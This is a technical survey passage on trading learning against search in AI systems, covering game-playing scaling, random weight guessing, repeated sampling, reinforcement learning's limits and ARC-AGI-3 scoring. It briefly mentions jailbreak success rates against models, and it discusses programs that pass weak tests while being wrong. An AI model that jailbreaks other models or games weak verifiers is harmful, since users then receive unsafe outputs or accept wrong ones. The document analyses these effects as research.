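Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises Jones's finding that playing strength in Hex, on the Elo rating scale, rises with the logarithm of training computation at the same rate on every board size. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros later found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. When they extended their curve to the famous programs for Go, chess and shogi, those programs fell well below it. Either the programs' networks were too small, by a factor of up to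 100, or the curve doesn't apply to such large games. They didn't settle which, so Jones's exchange rate shouldn't be assumed to hold outside Hex.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed the search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, to evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the resulting evaluations, about 15 billion in total. To choose a move, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest estimate without looking further ahead.

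The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because chess has far too many to store and most games soon reach a new one. The network had learned something general from Stockfish's evaluations. Its rating against other programs was only about 2300, and it was weaker than Stockfish. It also had trouble finishing won games, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when all the best options were almost certain to win.

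Most of the search took place during training rather than play. Stockfish spent about 0.05 seconds on each evaluation, so 15 billion of them amount to roughly 24 years of computing on one machine. That computation is worthwhile if the network then plays enough games. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but not that it could have become this strong without a search to learn from.

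Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers described a better-designed chess network that matched the strength of Ruoss and colleagues' program with a thirtieth of the computation.

### Guessing the weights of a network

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained small neural networks by blind search instead of the usual gradients. They drew all of a network's weights at random, checked whether the network classified every training image correctly, and repeated this until one did. On new images, these networks were about as accurate as networks trained with gradients.

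The method is feasible only with very few training images. If random networks chose between two possible labels as if by coin flip, about one in 65,000 would label 16 images correctly, but only one in 10³⁰¹ would label 1,000 correctly.

In these tests, most of the weight settings that fitted the training images also worked on new ones, because the design of the network already favoured rules that generalise. Gradient descent made the search faster without making its result much better, though many researchers had credited it with steering networks towards such rules.

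Later work showed that this holds only in part. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared guessed and trained networks of different sizes, again on small datasets. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but not the guessed ones, which suggests that gradient descent contributes something. Making them deeper affected both similarly. In 2025 Yotam Alexander and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of network, that guessing generalises less well as width increases and can do worse than gradient descent. The original finding is therefore weak evidence about the very wide networks in current use.

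### Guessing near pretrained weights

Guessing small changes to the weights of a pretrained large language model is a practical way to improve it, though guessing the weights from scratch would be hopeless. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and measured the hit rate of this blind search, which is how often the changed model did better on a task.

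The share of random changes that matched or beat the original model rose steeply with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from none of 500 for the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number, it rose from 8% to 60%. Most of the changed models were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

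Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 practice problems, and keeps the best 50. All 50 copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. But those methods gave only one answer to each question, and much of RandOpt's advantage disappeared when they also voted over 50 answers.

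Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every size. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect with a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. After the network had trained on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line well. Random changes to an untrained network produced almost no variety. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so random changes did not improve its predictions.

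Some of the improvement was only in the format of the answers. With RandOpt, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of this score, 19 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions that it had got wrong.

#### Do the weights need to change?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights. For each copy of the model, they added a fixed random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, so that the copy always favoured some tokens over others. They then selected among the copies and took a vote, as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this improved a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to the weights, with the same number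 of copies, gave 74.7%.

Dufour and colleagues then also removed the selection step. They drew 50 ordinary answers from the original model and took the most common one, which gave 77.7%. Variety and voting therefore explain most of the gain for strong models. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose correct answers are too rare to win a vote.

These results weaken the claim that RandOpt works because the pretrained weights are surrounded by experts. They don't rule such experts out, and the tests on language stopped at 7 billion parameters, where the hit rate that Gan and Isola measured was still rising. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) defends a version of the geometric explanation. It measured how wide a region of weights produces each of nine behaviours, then tried 300 random changes at each of several noise levels. It concludes that random search finds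 an expert when the region is wide but not when it is narrow.

On either explanation, the random search is short because the pretrained model already produces useful answers fairly often. Grading 5,000 copies on 200 problems takes a million answers, a small amount of computation compared with pretraining. Gan and Isola also found that the gains level off as the number of guesses grows, so the method may not reach skills far from those the model already has.

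### When does it pay to generate variants?

A system that can both learn and search has to divide its effort between them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a mathematical model of this choice. The environment has changed, and there is a gap between the system's behaviour and the best behaviour. In each generation, the system makes n variants of itself. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere between zero and a maximum ρ. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and learning then closes a further fraction λ of what remains. So

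new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old gap

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

In their main example, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. They count the generations needed to reduce the loss from imperfect behaviour to 1% of its starting value:

| Method | Generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same with 1 variant | 6.2 |
| The same with 2 variants | 4.9 |
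| The same with 10 variants | 3.9 |

Natural selection is slow here because only one individual in 10,000 starts with the best behaviour. Unlike in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, offspring inherit what their parents learned. The gain from the first variant is large partly because the chosen numbers let a single variant close a quarter of the gap on average, while learning closes only a tenth.

Extra variants always speed up adaptation, but they may take more effort than they save. Suppose a round of learning takes one unit of effort and each variant takes c. In the model, with the numbers above, the first variant lowers the total effort if c is below about 2.9, and a second is worth adding only if c is below about 0.38. Search is less useful when learning is more effective. If learning closed half the gap each round, the first variant would be worth adding only if c were below 0.44.

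Lo and Zhao also find that a system should make fewer variants when the problem is harder. This is compatible with blind search needing more trials for harder problems, because "harder" in their model means that even the best variant makes little progress. Every variant still moves in the right direction, so the model applies to gradual improvement and not to finding a rare output that most trials miss entirely.

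### What small, closed worlds leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the candidates were and what counted as success. This control let them vary learning and search separately. It also means that a single run can refute a claim that something is impossible, as the runs without learning by Santos and colleagues did. But a rate such as ten units of training for fifteen of search describes only the setting in which it was measured. Houghton calls the evolutionary simulation "simple to the point of caricature" and doubts that more detail would make it realistic.

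Perhaps the most important simplification in these experiments is that success can be recognised reliably. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms always know when they have found the right setting, and Hinton and Nowlan accept that this ability would have to evolve before learning could help. A game of Hex has a clear winner, and a mathematics benchmark has an answer key. Where success is harder to recognise, a system may have to rely on an evaluator that is slightly wrong.

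In Lo and Zhao's example, the best behaviour is to choose a certain action 60% of the time. If the evaluator scores 55% highest instead, learning and search move the system to 55%, and adding variants only gets it there sooner. Its score improves as fast as before. In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because individuals with the right behaviour leave more descendants. But the smaller the evaluator's error, the weaker this selection is. With a target of 55%, the population's remaining loss halves only about every 68 generations in the long run, whereas with a correct evaluator and one variant it halves in less than one generation.

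## Experiments on repeated sampling and reinforcement learning in language models

Sampling many answers to one question from a language model is a form of blind search, because the model draws each answer independently of the others. The model's training determines how often an answer is correct. Experiments with repeated sampling measure how many answers it takes to get a correct one, and experiments with reinforcement learning measure how much that number falls with further training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also lead a model to solutions it would almost never have sampled before.

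### Pass@k and coverage

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Researchers usually draw more than k answers to each problem and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. If c out of N answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − B(N − c, k) / B(N, k)

where B(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

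Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the k answers is correct. It therefore measures coverage, the probability a model gives to correct answers, better than it measures practical usefulness.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 for each of 300 faults in real software (the SWE-bench Lite benchmark). Some of their results were:

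| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma 2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia 160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

With 250 attempts per fault, a much weaker model overtook the best system of the time, which solved 43% of the software faults in one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The Pythia models were trained on little code, and 10,000 samples did not make up for that.

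These models are long obsolete, but the shape of the curves is still of interest. For most models and tasks, pass@k rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude and roughly followed

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the task. Once most problems are solved, this means that the share still unsolved is about a × k^(−b), which is a power law.

### Where the power law comes from

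The chance of continued failure on a single problem falls exponentially, but the average over many problems can follow a power law if enough of them are very hard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that this is what happens here. If f(p) is the density of problems with hit rate p, the share unsolved after k attempts is

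U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, attempts have almost certainly succeeded on every problem with a hit rate well above 1/k. Only the density near zero still matters, and there (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Suppose the density near zero is about A × p^(b−1) for some constant A. Then

U(k) ≈ A ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = A × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. In other words, the problems left after k attempts are roughly those with hit rates below 1/k, and their share shrinks as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, the average can follow this power law only if the density near zero has this form.

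If hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ninety-nine attempts leave 1% of the problems unsolved, and 999 leave 0.1%. If b = 0.5, very hard problems are more common, and it takes a hundred times as many attempts to reduce the unsolved share to a tenth of its value.

The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems, and removing the hardest problems can make the power law disappear. In tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, success rates against several leading models followed the power law, which is useful for forecasting harmful outputs. Against Llama 3 8B, success rates rose faster than any power law because all 159 requests succeeded within the allowed number of samples, leaving no tail of extremely hard ones.

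### The coverage principle

Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, so it is not obvious why correct answers should become common enough to find by sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical explanation. They compare the model with a source of good answers, such as an expert, and define the *coverage profile* as

Cov_N = Pr[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

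Here x is a random question, y is the expert's answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the expert gives this answer, and π̂(y|x) is the probability that the model does. Cov_N is the share of the expert's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the expert, so a lower value is better. If the expert gives an answer half the time and the model gives it once in 1,000 samples, the ratio is 500. That answer is included in Cov_N when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000.

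*Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Chen and colleagues proved that when n is a suitable constant multiple of N,

expert's success rate − best-of-n's success rate ≍ Cov_N

where ≍ means "equal up to constant factors". Best-of-n thus falls short of the expert by roughly the share of the expert's answers that are still too rare for n samples to find.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler guarantee that doesn't need an expert. If p is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and C is the average of 1/p over all questions, then best-of-n fails on at most a fraction C/n of them. This follows because (1 − p)ⁿ is at most e^(−np), which is less than 1/(np). If C is 100, best-of-n with 10,000 samples per question fails on at most 1% of questions. But best-of-n can make an output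 at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by average prediction loss, which can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 10,000 tosses, and a model learns from 1,000 tosses, none of which landed on the edge. If the model gives the edge a probability of zero, its expected loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But the model still covers the results of all but one toss in 10,000, on average.

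Prediction loss also adds up over the tokens of a long answer, so a bound on coverage that relies on the loss alone can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. Chen and colleagues proved that with next-token prediction, coverage can improve without depending on length in the same way. When they tested this on small models trained to find paths in graphs, the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the loss kept improving, so the version of a model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to sample from.

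The theorem assumes that good answers are reasonably common in the training data. It explains how a model gets coverage from human text, but not how it could produce kinds of solutions that nobody has written.

### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Reinforcement learning might supply such solutions, as it did when game-playing programs discovered strategies unknown to people. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that for language models it mostly does not. The study compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail verifier. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model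 solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model has a hit rate of 5% on each of two problems, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 on the training problems likewise rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 declined. On one competition, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve.

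Lucky guesses could explain part of the base model's advantage. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with wrong reasoning persist as the number of samples grows, and are more common on harder problems. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

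By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve. This suggests that the small models could learn new solutions when shown them.

Later work found the same pattern on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model got them all wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but it solved all 29 within 64 random samples. Much of the benefit of short training was in the format of the answers, although 2,000 more training steps also modestly improved the reasoning.

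#### Evidence that the set of solvable problems can grow

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) accepts that total pass@256 often falls but argues that the total hides a gain. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but as training went on, a larger number of problems could no longer be solved within that limit.

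Some of this movement must be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in one of every 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and then a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256, without any further training. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When the training updates came only from the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. At least part of the narrowing therefore comes from how developers train the model, not from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

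Model size may matter too, but the evidence is thin. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, measured pass@256 on four competitions of 30 questions each:

| Model size | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.483 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.633 | 0.642 |

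The order reverses at the larger size, but the difference there is only about one question out of 120. Dilkes and colleagues attribute the difference to a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. The limit cut off 21.6% of the larger base model's answers and 1.2% of the trained model's, so the trained model may simply have learned to finish within the limit.

Time limits affect many reported gains. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

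- finishing, which means answering before the tokens run out
- reliability, which means being right more often once finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed this for only about five. The starting models had already learned from stronger ones, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

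Some of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle the base model could always have produced the solution. If training raises a solution's hit rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it has only made an existing answer more likely, but nobody would have found that answer by sampling the base model. Whether a solution is new therefore depends on how many samples count as practical. At a few hundred samples, the evidence from models of up to 32 billion parameters mostly supports Yue and colleagues, though there are real exceptions.

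### Successes during training

The way models are trained helps explain these exceptions. A common method is to sample a group of answers to one question and raise the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by changing what the base model knew. They used one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. (There are 117.) They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the correct derivation, suppressed the derivation in a second copy and left a third unchanged. Then they applied reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward, and measured how often each copy solved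 the problem:

| Starting model | Before | Reward for the final answer only | Reward for correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation added | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Derivation suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding only the final answer improved the unchanged model little and the suppressed model not at all. Rewarding each of five key steps brought the unchanged model to 92.2%, and some of its solutions combined the steps differently from the derivation Clay and colleagues had used.

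The paper attributes the supposed limit of reinforcement learning to pass-or-fail rewards. The experiment supports this more strongly for solutions that are rare at the start than for solutions that are absent. The unchanged model already succeeded about once in 25 attempts, while the suppressed model earned more partial credit with rewards for steps but never reached the answer. The judge that gave the step rewards also had a known solution to this one problem, which nobody has for an open question.

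#### Counting successful groups

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how many successes reinforcement learning needs, using very small models trained from scratch on nine million simulated puzzle games. A key usually opens a chest in these games, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is the better bet. The researchers controlled how rarely the base model switched from key to hammer by changing how often the training games showed that switch.

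The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, which can be calculated before training begins. It is the sum, over all groups in the run, of the chance that at least one attempt in the group succeeds. When this number was about 10, one run in ten learned to switch. At 35, half did, and at 80, nine in ten did.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle, 138 for none, and only 19 for some. When the base model rarely switched, training made switching even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. No run succeeded when the games showed the switch in one of 232 relevant decisions. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

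The same procedure therefore reinforced existing behaviour in short runs and found a rare solution in longer ones. The threshold of 35 applies only to this artificial world, and nobody has yet tested the count on a large language model. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting short experiments that find no new solutions.

#### When more training is hopeless

For some problems, no realistic budget is enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses simplified language models in which only the last layer learns and each question has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer probability α, reinforcement learning can raise its probability to 1 − ε with about 1/α + 1/ε verifier checks, apart from a factor that depends on how clearly the model's features separate right from wrong tokens. The paper also proves that no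 method can do much better in general.

If the base model does no better than random guessing among v possible tokens at each of N positions, α is v^(−N), so the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. If the verifier also checks each token as the model writes it, the number grows only in proportion to N × v.

The exponential result describes the worst case, in which success on other questions doesn't help with this one. In practice, it sometimes does help. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the hammer on a certain obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general rule from the other obstacles.

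*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring, before training, whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes the solution more likely. If it can do neither, it needs other training first. The most disputed case is a model that knows the steps but doesn't combine them. In 2025 Yuan and colleagues taught models two functions, f and g, and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them the combination f(g(x)). But Qu's small models failed to learn combinations when they never sampled a complete solution, even though they had mastered every step. After a modest amount of direct training on combinations, reinforcement learning succeeded.

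### Coverage collapse

A model can also lose good answers it had at the start. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse* and prove that it can happen even when the average reward rises at every step.

Suppose a model chooses among three answers with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and gives them probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. In the basic method of reinforcement learning, called REINFORCE, each answer has a score that determines its probability. The method changes each score in proportion to

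probability × (reward − average reward)

The average reward here is 0.73, so the best answer's score rises by 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.027 and the second-best answer's by 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.119. The second-best answer gains more because the model already samples it more often. After one update with a step size of 1, its probability rises from 70% to 74%, while the best answer's probability falls from 10% to 9.7%. The average reward still rises, to 0.76.

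Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which this effect is extreme. The base model gives the best answer with probability at least 1/6, so best-of-26 sampling would find it with 99% probability. Under REINFORCE, the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small before the model learns to prefer it, and training then takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so drawing more samples per step would not prevent it.

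Such a collapse is impossible with a pass-or-fail reward and a single question, because the average reward then equals the probability of a correct answer. With many questions, the average can rise while some questions become unsolvable, as Yue and colleagues observed. The theorem shows that collapse is possible, but not that it explains every fall in pass@256.

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its base model. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, but a weak penalty takes effect too late to protect coverage, only after the best answer has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues recommend strongly penalising movement away from a recent version of the model and regularly updating that version. Each stage then allows only a small change, but the changes add up. They proved that, for simplified models, the total computation needed for training then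 depends on how often the base model gave the best answers, as it does for best-of-n.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

More samples help only if someone can recognise the correct one. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of answers to competition mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, Llama 3 8B's pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best of their methods for choosing a final answer without an answer key, which included majority voting, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Extra samples make it clearer which answer is most common, but that doesn't help majority voting if the most common answer is wrong.

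A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits repeated sampling. If each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability w, the first accepted answer is correct with probability p/(p + w), however many attempts are allowed.

Across many tasks, the results get worse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 50%, and half are hard, with p = 0.1%, while w is 1% for both. The last column counts each correct answer as +1 and each accepted wrong one as −4:

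| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with an accepted wrong answer | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 46% | 3% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 49% | 6% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 52% | 31% | −0.74 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. After that, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and on these the verifier is ten times more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. Four attempts are best in this example, even ignoring the compute used for sampling.

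Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They used the original tests from two benchmarks as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. One program that passed the original tests was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers, which those tests didn't check for. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

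Programs that passed the tests were also more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. Better verifiers would raise this limit, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. A proof checker such as Lean largely avoids the problem because it accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives.

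## Benchmarks that score how efficiently a system searches

An accuracy score gives the share of problems a system solved, but not how many candidates it tried. A system that finds the answer on its first try and one that first discards a million wrong answers can both score 80%. Limiting the number of submitted answers doesn't distinguish them if the second system can check candidates itself before submitting.

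This happened with ARC-AGI, the benchmark series that began with Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs contests on the benchmark, allowed two guesses per puzzle. But before it submits a guess, a program can invent as many rules as its computing power allows, test them on the example pairs and discard those that fail.

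The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, used a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private test puzzles, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle and reached about 50% on a public set. That result is closer to pass@k with a very large k than to ordinary accuracy. Later that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

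Later systems used their earlier attempts to guide new ones. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that makes at most 40 attempts per puzzle. The model Grok-4 first writes 30 candidate rules in English. If none fits all the examples, it revises each of the best five separately. If that also fails, it writes five more based on the best attempts together. The percentage of puzzles solved doesn't reflect these differences in method.

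### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games and counts the player's moves. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to learn both by playing. The game pauses while the player thinks.

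Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). Another 110 games are not public. ARC Prize uses half to test commercial models and half for its contest. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public finished it on their first try.

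The designers also tested how well blind search would do by having programs play each game at random for up to a million moves. Random play was supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for first levels, which serve as tutorials. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

The benchmark's score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for one completed level as

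level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level (the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even). A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 50. Its score is (20/50)² = 16%. Without the square it would be 40%, which ARC Prize considers too generous for such inefficient play. In official tests the system has to stop after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

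The maximum level score is 115%. The equation in the technical report would allow 132%, but the report's text also gives 115%. A system reaches this maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score.

The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a system completes the first four of five levels with scores of 100%, 100%, 25% and 25%, the game score is

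(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 31.7%

A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The final score, called *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), is the average over all games.

Unlike Chis-Ciure and Levin's K, RHAE doesn't depend on an assumed random walk, because it compares two players on the same problem. It does depend on the choice of human baseline. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median one, partly because a single lucky run could set an unfairly tight standard. The median covers only people who completed the level, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that many didn't. Only two of 14 players finished the game bp35, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. A score of 100% therefore means matching people who succeeded,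 which is harder than matching a typical person. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores it has verified on its semi-private games. Together with its separate reports, they give this sequence of best scores in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
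| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

Scores rose suddenly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released after the launch, still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%.

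The contest has stricter conditions, because entries must run on limited hardware without internet access. ARC Prize announced the 2026 winners on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with a score of 72.56%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results by level. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models mostly either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to waste many more actions than people even in games they could finish, as brute-force methods do. For leading models, the action count therefore adds less to a completion score than the benchmark's designers had hoped.

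### The same model with a better memory

Astra's two September scores come from the same model in different harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The *provider adapter* uses OpenAI's own functions to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had tested this kind of change in July on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. The harness kept the moves and the model's brief comments, but deleted the oldest once the text passed 175,000 characters. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old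 material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

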